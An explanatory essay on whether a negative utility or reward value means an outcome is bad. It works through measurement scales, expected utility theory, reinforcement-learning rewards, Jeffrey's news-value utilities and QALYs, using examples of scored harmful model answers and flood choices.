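# Whether a negative utility or reward value signals that an outcome is bad

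## What a minus sign on an outcome could mean

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns from numerical feedback. Both assign numbers to outcomes. Decision theorists call the number a utility, and they assign utilities so that an agent's preferences among gambles follow the expected utility, which is the average weighted by probability. Reinforcement learning researchers call the number a reward, and they train the program to collect as much of it as possible. Many of these numbers are negative, and whether a negative number means that the outcome is bad depends on how the zero point was set and on what the agent or program does with the numbers. Moving the zero point has no effect in some standard methods but reverses the behaviour in others.

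Suppose a language model writes four harmful answers to someone who wants to poison a neighbour's dog. A scorer gives a complete recipe -10, two sketchier answers -9 and -8, and a vague hint -7. A colleague who agrees with the scorer about everything adds 100 to each score to avoid minus signs, which gives 90, 91, 92 and 93. The new scores look like good exam marks, while the original ones look like a condemnation. But the order and the gaps are the same, so the original list seems to contain nothing extra that would help someone pick an answer or help a training procedure adjust the model.

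### Three readings of "bad"

"Negative means bad" could mean that the outcome is worse than the other outcomes on offer. Expressing this takes only an ordering, with no zero point. Brogan (1919), in *The Fundamental Value Universal*, defined the worst member of a class in this way, as the one that every other member is better than. But on this reading the vague hint is not bad, since it is better than everything else on the list, and it still has a minus sign. The minus signs in the example must therefore mean something else or have no meaning.

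The minus signs could mean that each answer is worse than some reference point. In *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, the philosopher John Broome (1993) argues that much ordinary talk of good and bad works like this. There is often an obvious standard of comparison, and for an event it is usually what would otherwise have happened. For example, it is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew, because forgetting it would have been worse. For a harmful answer, the obvious standard is a refusal. If the scorer ranks a refusal along with the four answers, the ordering shows that all four are worse than refusing. Giving the refusal a score of zero lets the minus signs record this, although someone still has to say that the refusal is the standard.

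Sometimes the standard lies outside the ranking. Broome gives the example of a complete ranking of human lives from worst to best. Comparing these lives with one another can't show which are worth living, in the sense that it is better for the life to be lived than not. That requires comparing a world that contains the life with a world that does not, and the ranking contains only lives. Similarly, a ranking of the four answers doesn't show which are better than refusing if nobody has considered refusing.

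The remaining possibility is that the minus sign means the outcome is bad without comparing it to anything. Broome explains this by comparing goodness with width and attractiveness. "An electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower than an electron, so width has an absolute zero, at the end of its scale. Attractiveness has its zero, perhaps a vague one, somewhere in the middle, with repellent things below it. If goodness were like attractiveness, a minus sign could show that an outcome is bad in this absolute sense. An ordering of outcomes could not show this, just as ranking things by attractiveness does not show which of them are repellent.

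Broome does not believe that goodness has a natural zero. The best candidate he finds is an empty life, with no pleasure, no pain and nothing else that makes a life better or worse. Pain has a natural zero, so perhaps a life has one too. In reply, he imagines a person who is unconscious from birth to death and asks whether it would have been better if she had never lived. People can sensibly disagree about that, so an empty life is not neutral by definition. He therefore accepts a natural zero for wellbeing but not for goodness. He applies the same thinking to whether it is terrible to die at 82. Dying at 82 is worse than dying later and better than dying sooner, and he thinks no significant question remains once we have said what it is better and worse than.

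In *Detaching Betterness From Value*, Rønnow-Rasmussen objects to this reduction because "better" covers more than goodness. One dish can be better than another because it is tastier, and one person better than another because they are more admirable. Anyone who defines "good" through "better" has to show that these comparisons also involve goodness. He is inclined to think they do, so he is asking for an argument more than refuting the reduction. On either view, a ranking of the four answers does not by itself show where good stops and bad begins, because Broome needs a standard of comparison to draw that line and his opponents need an absolute fact.

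Decision theorists reach a similar result by starting from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes two people who rank the same three holidays in the same order and would accept the same gambles among them, though for one the options range from "living hell to a dream come true" and for the other from bad to quite bad. The textbook chapter *Utilities* adds that a person's favourite option may leave him miserable, because the alternatives are even worse. The vague hint is likewise a favourite because the alternatives are worse. *Decision Theory* concludes that an option has no absolute utility without further assumptions. These would need support, such as the argument, mentioned in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory*, that a rational agent's preferences should include a privileged option with a utility of zero.

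### Scales and their zeros

Temperature raises the same problem without the temptation to moralise. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, only the order of the numbers matters. Any other numbers in the same order would do as well, so the four answers could score 1, 2, 50 and 900. But averages of such numbers are meaningless. A coin toss between the recipe (-10) and the hint (-7) averages -8.5, which is higher than the -9 of getting the third answer for certain. If we relabel the recipe as -100, the order stays the same, but the average drops to -53.5, which is lower than -9. The answers themselves haven't changed, so a chooser who faces gambles needs more than an ordering.

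On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the gaps between values are also meaningful. In Celsius, the usual example, the step from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the step from 20 °C to 25 °C. This is still true in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 18 and 9 degrees. But we can't conclude that 20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C, because the same two temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F. The zero is a convention, and temperatures below it get negative numbers. The University of Nottingham's *Interval Scales of Measurement* warns students that 0 °C does not mean "no temperature".

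On a ratio scale, ratios between values are also meaningful, and the zero is fixed. Kelvin is a ratio scale. Its unit is the same size as a Celsius degree, but its zero is the lowest possible temperature, so you convert from Celsius by adding 273.15. A temperature of -10 °C becomes 263.15 K, without a minus sign. You can still change the unit of a ratio scale by multiplying every value by a positive constant, but you can't add a constant, because that would move the zero.

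The minus sign on a Celsius temperature still carries information, but only for people who know the reference point. If they know that zero marks the freezing point of water, they can infer from -10 °C that the puddles have frozen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* observe that measurement theorists count the Celsius zero as arbitrary in principle, although choosing the fixed points in practice took complex empirical work. The Kelvin scale is an imperfect model for absolute badness because its zero is the lowest point, like the zero of width, so it has no negative temperatures in the everyday sense. A scale of absolute good and bad would need a fixed zero with values on both sides.

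A positive affine transformation replaces every value u with au + b, where a is greater than zero and b is any constant. A shift is a positive affine transformation with a = 1, so it just adds b to every value. The colleague who wrote down 90 to 93 shifted the scores by 100.

| Scale | Changes that do no damage | The scores -10, -9, -8, -7 after one such change | Does the sign survive every such change? |
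|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any that keep the order | 1, 2, 50, 900 | no |
| Interval | any positive affine transformation | 90, 91, 92, 93 | no |
| Ratio | multiplication by a positive constant | -100, -90, -80, -70 | yes |

In decision theory, utilities form an interval scale, a result that goes back to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller whose utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 0.75 and 1. Multiplying these by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 4 and 5, which describe the same preferences. Subtracting 2 from the original figures also preserves the preferences, but it makes all three utilities negative (-2, -1.25 and -1). These negative values don't imply that the traveller should stay at home.

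### Rewards, returns and episodes

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts in steps and receives a reward, a single number, after each step. An episode is one run of the task, such as a game of chess or one answer to a prompt. Termination is the end of the episode, and no reward counts after it.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Often designers discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

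$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Here R₁ is the reward for the first step, R₂ is the reward for the second, and so on, and γ is a number from 0 to 1. When γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards.

A learner's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training changes the policy to raise the expected return. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, and one can treat the whole answer as a single action. If the only reward comes when the answer is complete, as with the four answers about the dog, the reward equals the return. Many training methods subtract a baseline, a number chosen for comparison, from the reward or return. The difference is called the advantage, and a sampled answer becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

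Negative rewards are common in tasks where nothing bad happens, so one has to know how the designer built the task to interpret the sign of a return. A designer can set up a hole of golf as a learning task by giving a reward of -1 for every stroke until the ball is in the hole. The undiscounted return is then minus the number of strokes, and the best possible return is -1, for a hole in one. In chess the customary rewards are +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. A minus sign there does mean that the player lost, but only because the designer assigned zero to a draw. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would rank the three results just as well.

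### The shift test

One can test whether the zero matters in a given case by adding the same constant to every number and seeing what changes. The relevant changes are in which option comes out best for a chooser, and in how training alters the policy and which policy does best in the end for a learner. Stevens used the same test to classify scales. If one can add a constant and the scale still serves its purpose, he wrote, "it is proof positive that we are not concerned with a ratio scale". *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, gives the underlying principle that statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale are of little use in science.

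If nothing changes, the sign carried no information for that use. Adding a large enough constant makes every number in a finite list positive, and adding a smaller one can put the zero point anywhere within the list. Adding 8.5 to the four scores turns them into -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Two of the answers now have positive scores, but all four are as harmful as before. Group normalization, a step in some methods for training language models, makes this same shift by subtracting the mean score, and then rescales the result. If something does change, the position of zero matters. To conclude that negative means bad, one also has to find out what sits at zero and whether being worse than it is bad in any of the senses above.

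Whether adding a constant to every score changes what a program does depends on how the program uses the scores. In this example, the vague hint is the highest-scoring answer, and adding 100 to every score raises its score from below zero to above zero. A program that always prints the highest-scoring answer prints the hint before and after the shift. A program that prints the highest-scoring answer unless its score is below zero prints nothing before the shift and the hint after it, because its rule compares the score with zero.

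A shift adds the same constant to every value, and it is easy to miss one. Suppose the model can also refuse, and a refusal scores 0. A chooser who maximises the score now refuses, since 0 is more than the hint's -7. Adding 100 to all five scores puts the refusal at 100 and the hint at 93, so the chooser still refuses. Adding 100 to only the four answers leaves the refusal at 0 and makes it the worst option. An omitted value can be hard to spot when nobody has written it down. For example, a learner gets no reward after an episode ends, which is equivalent to getting 0 for every further step the episode might have had. Adding a constant to the reward for each step taken leaves those zeros unchanged.

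## A chooser who maximises expected utility among harmful outcomes

Utilities form an interval scale, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change what they represent about a chooser. This follows from how utilities are measured. In the early twentieth century, ordinalists such as the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that choices are the only secure evidence about utility. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. On the ordinalist view, this reveals only an order, which would make expected utility useless because averages are meaningless on an ordinal scale. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used choices between gambles to measure the gaps between utilities.

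Suppose an engineer controls the sluice on a swollen river, and something will flood whatever she does. She thinks a flooded car park is bad, a flooded farm worse and a flooded hospital worst. This ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another. But we can also ask her which gambles between flooding the car park and flooding the hospital she would accept in place of flooding the farm, and her answers show where the farm falls on a scale between the other two.

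### The axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The theorem requires four things of the preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
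- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes "B with some probability, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with the same probability, otherwise C".

All four are about comparisons. None of them mentions a good outcome, a bad outcome or a zero.

Continuity is the axiom people may want to reject when the outcomes are terrible. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a pessimist who judges every lottery by the worst thing that could happen. A pessimistic engineer would flood the farm rather than accept one chance in a million of flooding the hospital. No gamble between the car park and the hospital is as good to her as the farm, so her choices don't maximise the expected value of any utility function. In defence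 of continuity, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many people think they would never risk their lives for $10, yet would cross a street, at a tiny risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

Real people follow independence less reliably. Osborne and Rubinstein report the answers of 7,932 students to two questions. The first offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The second offered an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain. The options in the first question are those in the second preceded by a 75% chance of getting nothing, so independence requires the same preference both times. Of the students, 51% answered consistently, while 44% took the $4,000 gamble in the first question and the certain $3,000 in the second. Osborne and Rubinstein count themselves in the 44% and see nothing wrong with it. The theorem therefore describes an idealised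 chooser, and many sensible people don't choose that way.

### The theorem and why only two numbers are free

The theorem has two parts, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* proves both. First, if a chooser's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a function u that assigns each outcome a number such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. Second, u is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that another function v describes the same preferences if and only if v = au + b for some a > 0 and some b.

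To construct u, we give the best outcome, flooding the car park, a utility of 1 and the worst, flooding the hospital, a utility of 0. We then find the gamble between these two that the engineer considers exactly as good as flooding the farm. If that gamble has a 5/8 chance of the car park and a 3/8 chance of the hospital, the farm's utility is 5/8, or 0.625. We would find the utility of any other outcome in the same way.

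This works for lotteries too. By independence, we can replace the farm in any lottery with its matching gamble, and she finds the new lottery just as good. If we do this for every outcome and multiply out the probabilities, each lottery becomes a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. She prefers the lottery with the greater chance of the best outcome. That chance is the expected value of the indifference probabilities.

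The proof of the second part is short. The lecture slides *Uncertainty* set it out by taking any other function v that describes the same preferences. Write α for the indifference probability of an outcome x. The chooser is indifferent between x and its matching gamble, so v must give both the same expected value:

$$v(x) = \alpha\, v(\text{best}) + (1-\alpha)\, v(\text{worst})$$

Rearranging gives

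$$v(x) = \big[v(\text{best}) - v(\text{worst})\big]\,\alpha + v(\text{worst})$$

This has the form aα + b. The multiplier a is the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes, so it is positive. The constant b is the value of the worst outcome.

The engineer's preferences fix α for each flood but not the two end values, which whoever writes down the scale can choose freely as long as the best flood gets the higher number. Choosing -2 for the car park and -10 for the hospital makes a = 8 and b = -10, so the farm's value is 8 × 5/8 - 10 = -5. The floods all get negative values if both end values are negative, and all get positive values if both are positive.

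### A gamble in which every outcome is harmful

The engineer must now choose whether to open the sluice. If she opens it, the farm will certainly flood, which has a utility of -5. If she keeps it shut, either the hospital floods (-10) or only the car park does (-2), with equal probability, so the expected utility is -6. She opens the sluice because that has the higher expected utility. The table shows how changing the numbers affects this choice.

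| Scale | Hospital | Farm (sluice open) | Car park | Even gamble (sluice shut) | Higher expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | -10 | -5 | -2 | -6 | open |
| Add 20 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 14 | open |
| Add 20, then multiply by 3 | 30 | 45 | 54 | 42 | open |
| Original multiplied by -1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 6 | shut |

Adding 20 to each outcome adds exactly 20 to each option, because the probabilities within an option sum to 1. For the gamble,

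$$\tfrac12(-10+20) + \tfrac12(-2+20) = -6 + 20 = 14$$

Both options go up by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 1. Multiplying by 3 widens the gap to 3 but doesn't change which option has the higher value.

Changing the utilities in a way that preserves only their order can change which option is chosen. With utilities of 10, 15 and 18, the gamble averages 14, which is less than the farm's 15. Cubing them gives the gamble an average of 3,416, which is more than the farm's 3,375. MIT OpenCourseWare explains that a non-linear transformation of the utilities describes someone with different preferences over lotteries.

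So what information do the utilities carry? As with Celsius temperatures, ratios of the values themselves do not survive a shift: the hospital's number is twice the farm's on the original scale and two-thirds of it after adding 20. Differences do better, since the step from farm to car park is 3 both before and after the shift, but multiplying by 3 turns it into 9. Ratios of differences survive both changes. With A for the car park, B for the farm and C for the hospital,

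$$\frac{u(A)-u(B)}{u(B)-u(C)} = \frac{-2+5}{-5+10} = \frac{3}{5}$$

On the last of the three scales the ratio is again 3/5, since (54 - 45)/(45 - 30) = 9/15. The constant b cancels in each difference and the multiplier a cancels in the division. The ratio is also the highest odds of the hospital against the car park at which the engineer will accept the gamble. She is indifferent when the chance of the hospital is 3/8 and the chance of the car park is 5/8, and 3/8 divided by 5/8 is 3/5.

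### The outcome that stayed at zero

When adding a constant to utilities seems to reverse a choice, usually the constant has not been added to every outcome. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* (Liron, 2016), a LessWrong post, gives vanilla ice cream a utility of 3 and chocolate 8. A 50% chance of chocolate is worth 4, so it is better than getting vanilla for certain. Adding 4 to both makes vanilla 7 and chocolate 12. Half of 12 is 6, so vanilla now seems better, contrary to the theorem. This calculation omits the gamble's other outcome, whose utility also rises from 0 to 4.

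Commenters quickly found the mistake. The puzzle has a third outcome, getting no ice cream, which happens when someone gambles on chocolate and loses. Nobody wrote down its utility of 0, and it stayed at 0 when the other two utilities went up by 4. If it also goes up by 4, the gamble is worth half of 12 plus half of 4, which is 8, and it beats vanilla's 7 as it did before the increase. One commenter recommended thinking only in ratios of differences. The difference between chocolate and no ice cream is 8/3 times the difference between vanilla and no ice cream, whether the three utilities are 0, 3 and 8 or 4, 7 and 12.

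A shift raises an option's expected utility by its constant multiplied by the probability of the outcomes it is applied to. The shift was not applied to an outcome that had half the probability in the chocolate gamble, so the gamble's expected utility rose by only 2, while vanilla's rose by the full 4.

The same slip can be more serious when the named outcomes are harmful. Suppose the engineer also has a pump with a 60% chance of preventing any flood and a 40% chance of failing, which would flood the hospital. With "no flood" at 0, the pump has an expected utility of 0.4 × (-10) = -4. This is better than the farm's -5, so she uses the pump. Now suppose a colleague adds 20 to the three floods on her list but not to the dry town, which wasn't on it. The farm is now 15 and the pump is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so she would flood the farm. A flooded hospital (10) also now ranks above a town with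 no flood (0). If the colleague adds 20 to the dry town as well, the pump is worth 16 and she uses it, as before.

The choice in that example reversed because the colleague changed the difference in utility between the floods and the dry town, not because she removed the minus signs. Subtracting 20 from the utility of each flood and leaving the dry town's alone would also have made those differences wrong, even though every flood would have kept its minus sign.

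### Turning the scale upside down

The last row of the table shows why the multiplier a must be positive. Multiplying the original utilities by -1 gives 10 for the hospital, 5 for the farm and 2 for the car park. The list looks better now that every number is positive, but a chooser who maximises these numbers keeps the sluice shut, and if she could pick any flood for certain, she would pick the hospital. Negation reverses all her strict preferences, both among certain outcomes and among gambles. Researchers once accidentally negated the reward while training a language model.

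A shift can make every number negative without changing the preferences. Subtracting 100 from 30, 45 and 54 gives -70, -55 and -46, and the engineer still opens the sluice. A list can also lose all its minus signs and describe reversed preferences, so counting them doesn't show whether a change to the scale has altered the preferences. The preferences are unchanged if the best outcome still has the highest number and the ratios of differences are intact.

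For gambles with finitely many outcomes, all of this follows from the theorem. But some gambles with infinitely many outcomes have no expected utility, so the theorem doesn't cover them. For example, suppose a gamble yields a utility of -2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, -8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The terms of its expected utility are -1, +1, -1, +1 and so on, so the running total alternates between -1 and 0 forever. *Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) proposes treating the two symmetries as axioms that cover these cases too, so that shifting or stretching the values of all outcomes never changes a comparison, and negating them always reverses it.

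Together with more orthodox axioms, this makes the gamble exactly as good as a certain utility of -1/2. The figure follows if the gamble has some value V. Half the time, the gamble pays -2. The other half of the time, it becomes a copy of the original with every payoff multiplied by -2, which by the symmetries is worth -2V. So V = ½(-2) + ½(-2V) = -1 - V, and V = -1/2. This minus sign is as conventional as any other. If 1 is added to every utility, the same gamble is as good as a certain +1/2.

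### Reading the sign anyway

There is still a sensible argument for paying attention to the sign, based on how people write utilities down. An engineer who assigns floods utilities of -10, -5 and -2 has almost certainly set an ordinary dry day at zero and counted down from there. Anyone who sees the list can infer that she would prefer the dry day to any of the floods, and they will nearly always be right. This habit is so common that people follow it without noticing. For example, Liron never mentioned the utility of going without ice cream, but the commenters easily guessed that it was zero.

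The position of zero affects what people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. Some were told that one programme would save 200 people, and that the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Others were told about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In the first version 72% chose the certain option, and in the second only 22% did. If deaths count as negative numbers, the second version is the first with 600 subtracted from every figure (200, 600 and 0 become -400, 0 and -600), which would not change the choice of someone who maximises expected utility.

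This is good evidence about people, but it doesn't show that the sign of a utility is meaningful for a chooser who satisfies the axioms. The programmes have the same consequences under both descriptions, so a chooser with fixed utilities for those consequences makes the same choice under both. We can infer from the engineer's -5 that she would prefer a dry day, but only because we know where zero is on her scale, just as we need to know where zero is on the Celsius scale to infer from -10 °C that puddles will freeze. A colleague with the same preferences could set zero below the worst flood on record and write 30, 45 and 54 without welcoming any of the floods.

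Even when everyone knows the convention, a negative sign shows only that an outcome is worse than the status quo. Someone enjoying a very good holiday could reasonably give a pleasant day at home -1, and someone whose house is already under water could give +5 to a flood that stops at the first floor. The theory would have a meaningful zero only if it included the privileged zero-utility option that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions. Ratios of distances from that option would then be meaningful, so "twice as bad as flooding the farm" could be a fact about the engineer's preferences. People have proposed fixed zeros such as death or a default outcome, but these are additions to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

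### When every option does harm

Without such an addition, a chooser whose options are all harmful picks the one with the highest expected utility, as she would from any other set of options. The engineer therefore floods the farm, and the minus sign on -5 gives her no reason not to.

A rule against choosing anything with a negative utility would not be a rule about her preferences, because it gives different results when the utility scale is shifted, like the program that printed no answer with a score below zero. It is also impossible to follow on the original scale. Even leaving the sluice alone, which may feel like declining to choose, is an even gamble between the hospital and the car park, with an expected utility of -6. If she has another way out, such as calling in a colleague who can divert the river, that is a further option with its own expected utility, and she should compare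 it with the rest.

Osborne and Rubinstein describe someone who sorts all outcomes into good and bad and cares only about the total probability of getting a good one. These preferences satisfy continuity and independence, and can be represented by a utility of 1 for every good outcome and 0 for every bad one. An engineer with such preferences is indifferent between the three floods, including the one that hits the hospital, whether she sorts them all as bad or all as good. We therefore cannot tell from her preferences among the floods which way she sorted them.

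The ordinary engineer does care how bad each flood is, but her choices don't reveal it either. Suppose that on her day off she can have a walk, a concert or a week in Venice, with utilities of 40, 45 and 48 on her original scale, each 50 more than the corresponding flood. Replacing the floods with treats changes the outcomes, whereas relabelling only changes the numbers assigned to them. Goodsell distinguishes the two and compares relabelling to switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. For gambles like hers, though, expected utility theory gives the same verdict in both cases. She takes the concert for certain over an even gamble between the walk and Venice, just as she took the farm over the hospital and the car park. A single list of all six outcomes shows that she prefers every treat to every flood. But if the treats and floods are listed separately, with the worst outcome on each list set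 to 0 and the best to 1, both lists read 0, 0.625 and 1, and the numbers don't show which list is about the floods.

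## Utility scales with a fixed zero

A chooser's preferences among gambles don't fix a zero, so anyone who wants one must choose it. In Jeffrey's decision theory, zero is what the chooser already expects. In health economics it is death, and in some definitions of harm it is what a person could reasonably count on. A negative value means that an outcome is worse than the chosen zero, so its meaning differs between scales, and the same injury can be above zero on one and below it on another.

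### The value of no news

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's chooser ranks lotteries. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey has her rank propositions instead, such as "the farm floods", by how much she would welcome each as news. She gives every proposition a probability as well as a utility. If X and Y can't both be true, the utility of "X or Y" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

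$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X)+P(Y)}$$

Some propositions are no news at all. The engineer already knows that the farm will either flood or not flood, so hearing this should neither please nor disappoint her. Jeffrey gives such a proposition, a tautology, a utility of zero. If we now put "not X" in place of Y, the left side becomes zero and the probabilities underneath add up to 1, which leaves

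$$0 = P(X)\,U(X) + P(\text{not } X)\,U(\text{not } X)$$

and therefore

$$U(\text{not } X) = -\frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not } X)}\,U(X)$$

As long as X is neither certain nor impossible, the utilities of X and "not X" have opposite signs, unless both are zero. So a proposition has positive utility exactly when the chooser prefers it to its negation. Jeffrey calls such a proposition good, and a proposition is bad if she prefers its negation.

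The fraction in the formula explains why most good news is only mildly good. Suppose someone thinks her house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, and the fire has a utility of -999. Then "no fire" has a utility of +1. She expected no fire, so learning that there won't be one changes little.

Suppose someone knows that exactly one of three harms will happen. She thinks them equally likely, and on some other scale their utilities are -10, -9 and -8. "One of the three will happen" is no news to her, and its utility on that scale is the average, -9. Adding 9 to every utility moves it to zero and gives the harms utilities of -1, 0 and +1. The mildest harm now counts as good. She would rather hear that it will happen than hear its negation, "one of the two worse harms will happen", which has a utility of -1/2. In the same way, a patient who expected a broken hip may be delighted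 to hear that it is a broken wrist.

A list that started as 90, 91 and 92 would give the same three numbers, since the average is subtracted either way. Relabelling therefore can't remove the information in the sign. But that information is about how the outcome compares with what she expected, and it changes when her expectations do, even if the harms stay the same.

| Probabilities of the worst, middle and mildest harm | Average on the original scale | Jeffrey utilities |
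|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | -9 | -1, 0, +1 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | -8.3 | -1.7, -0.7, +0.3 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | -9.7 | -0.3, +0.7, +1.7 |

Someone who expects the worst harm gives even the middle harm a positive utility, because it would be welcome news. If they are certain the worst harm will happen, they give it a utility of zero, because it is no longer news to them.

Although a certain catastrophe and certain safety both have a utility of zero, the chooser can still have reason to prefer safety, because the two zeros belong to different states of belief. Similarly, a thermometer reset to zero every morning would read zero on both the hottest and the coldest day of the year, even though the days were not equally warm. To compare catastrophe with safety, the chooser has to value both from a single state of belief in which both are possible. Safety then has the higher utility.

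Jeffrey treats acts as propositions too, so the same thing happens to options. The engineer from the last section could open the sluice and flood the farm (-5), or keep it shut and risk the hospital (-6). If she thinks she is equally likely to do either, "I open the sluice" has a utility of +1/2, though she still cares about the farm. However bad her best option is, its utility is always above zero unless she is indifferent between all her options or already certain what she will do.

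It is doubtful that Jeffrey's zero turns utility into a ratio scale, on which one piece of news could be twice as good as another. James M. Joyce mentions an old criticism that preferences in Jeffrey's theory don't determine a single set of probabilities and utilities, even after we choose a zero and a unit. For example, the preferences among the three harms that fit equal probabilities and utilities of -1, 0 and +1 also fit probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 with utilities of -2, 0 and +2/3. Both versions average zero, and both rank every combination, such as "the worst or the middle harm", in the same order. In the first version, the worst harm is as far below zero as the mildest is above it, and in the second it is three times as far. The signs are the same in both because they depend only on whether she prefers a proposition to a tautology.

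### Defining good and bad from better

Other philosophers had already tried to define "good" and "bad" in terms of "better". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes two main attempts. Brogan, whose definition of "worst" appeared earlier, called something good if it is better than its negation and bad if it is worse, which is also how Jeffrey uses the words. Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa (1966) called a state of affairs indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation. They then called a state good if it is better than some indifferent state, and bad if it is worse than some indifferent state.

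These definitions can give different results. It is better for nobody in the room to have a toothache than for somebody to have one, so nobody having one is good on Brogan's definition. But someone might think that the absence of pain adds no value to the world, and rank it equal to an indifferent state such as a beach having an even number of pebbles. It would then not be good on Chisholm and Sosa's definition.

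A neutral standard doesn't necessarily make all three harms bad. If we rank them as news, the middle harm is indifferent, since it and its negation both have a utility of zero. The mildest harm is better than the middle one, so it is good on Chisholm and Sosa's definition as well. We get the verdict most people would expect only if we rank the harms by what they contribute in themselves. The even number of pebbles then ranks above all three harms, so all three are bad.

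Gustafsson (2016), in *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*, discusses the more general objection that earlier definitions of this kind rule out some reasonable theories of value just by how they define the words. For example, a pessimist who thinks that every possible state of affairs is bad contradicts himself on Brogan's definition, because if a state is worse than its negation, the negation is better and therefore good. Someone who says that each of the three harms would be bad, whichever one happens, has the same problem. The philosopher Erik Carlson proposed new definitions to avoid this objection, but Gustafsson disputes that they succeed.

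Many moral philosophers draw a stronger conclusion, that even a complete ranking of things from better to worse would leave out which of them are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) suggests a reply based on the word "tall". Someone could know which women are taller than which and still not know whether "she is tall" is true, because that depends on whom the speaker is comparing her with, which is a fact about the conversation rather than a further fact about tallness.

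This fits Broome's view that goodness reduces to betterness. He thinks the obvious standard to compare a proposition with is its negation, and he cites Jeffrey for working the idea out. It also explains why "the mildest harm is good" sounds wrong. Jeffrey compares the harm with the other two, while anyone who hears the sentence out of context compares it with no harm, and both can be right about the ranking.

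### Death at zero

Health economists have to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. To do so they use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in perfect health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998), in *The Zero-Condition*, write the utility of living T years in health state Q and then dying as

$$U(Q, T) = V(Q) \times T$$

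where V(Q) is the value of the state per year. Ten years in a state with a value of 0.7 are worth 7 QALYs. Being dead has a value of 0, and most people consider some states worse than that, so those states have negative values.

The time trade-off is a common way to measure V(Q). An interviewer asks how many years in perfect health would be as good as, for example, ten years in health state Q. Someone who answers "seven" gives the state a value of 7/10. The method fails for a state worse than death, because no length of time in perfect health is as bad as ten years in that state.

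A gamble can do the job instead. Suppose a respondent is indifferent between dying now and taking a gamble with a 1/6 chance of perfect health and a 5/6 chance of the bad state, for the same number of years in both cases. Then

$$0 = \tfrac16 \times 1 + \tfrac56 \times V(Q)$$

and V(Q) is -0.2. This is the method that placed the flooded farm between the car park and the hospital, except that the outcome in the middle is now death and somebody has already decided to call it zero.

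Because the formula multiplies the value by a duration, the position of zero now affects the ranking. At -0.2 a year, ten years come to -2 and five years to -1, so five years rank higher. If we add 0.3 to the yearly value, ten years come to 1 and five years to 0.5, so ten years rank higher. Adding a constant to an interval scale shouldn't change the ranking, but it does here because the five years the person doesn't live through still count as 0.

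| Scale | Ten years in the state | Five years in the state, then five years dead | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.2 a year alive, 0 a year dead | -2 | -1 | five years |
| Add 0.3 to the years alive only | 1 | 0.5 | ten years |
| Add 0.3 to all ten years | 1 | 2 | five years |

Adding the constant to the years spent dead as well, as in the last row, restores the original ranking and gap of 1. The middle row contains the same mistake as the ice cream puzzle.

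Miyamoto and colleagues' derivation of the formula helps clarify what a negative health value means. It needs only two assumptions beyond expected utility theory. First, people are risk-neutral about length of life, so ten years for certain are as good as an even chance of five or fifteen. This makes the utility of each health state a straight line when plotted against years. Second, the zero-condition says that all health states are equally good when they last for no time, since nobody can be ill rather than healthy for zero years. The lines for all states therefore meet at zero duration. Miyamoto and colleagues set the utility at that point to 0, which they describe as convenient.

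We could therefore raise every line by 7 without changing any preference. The line for a state worse than death would start at 7 and still slope downwards. V(Q) is that slope, the difference one more year makes, and raising the whole line doesn't change it. Its sign reflects the person's preferences, and a negative V(Q) means she would rather spend less time in the state.

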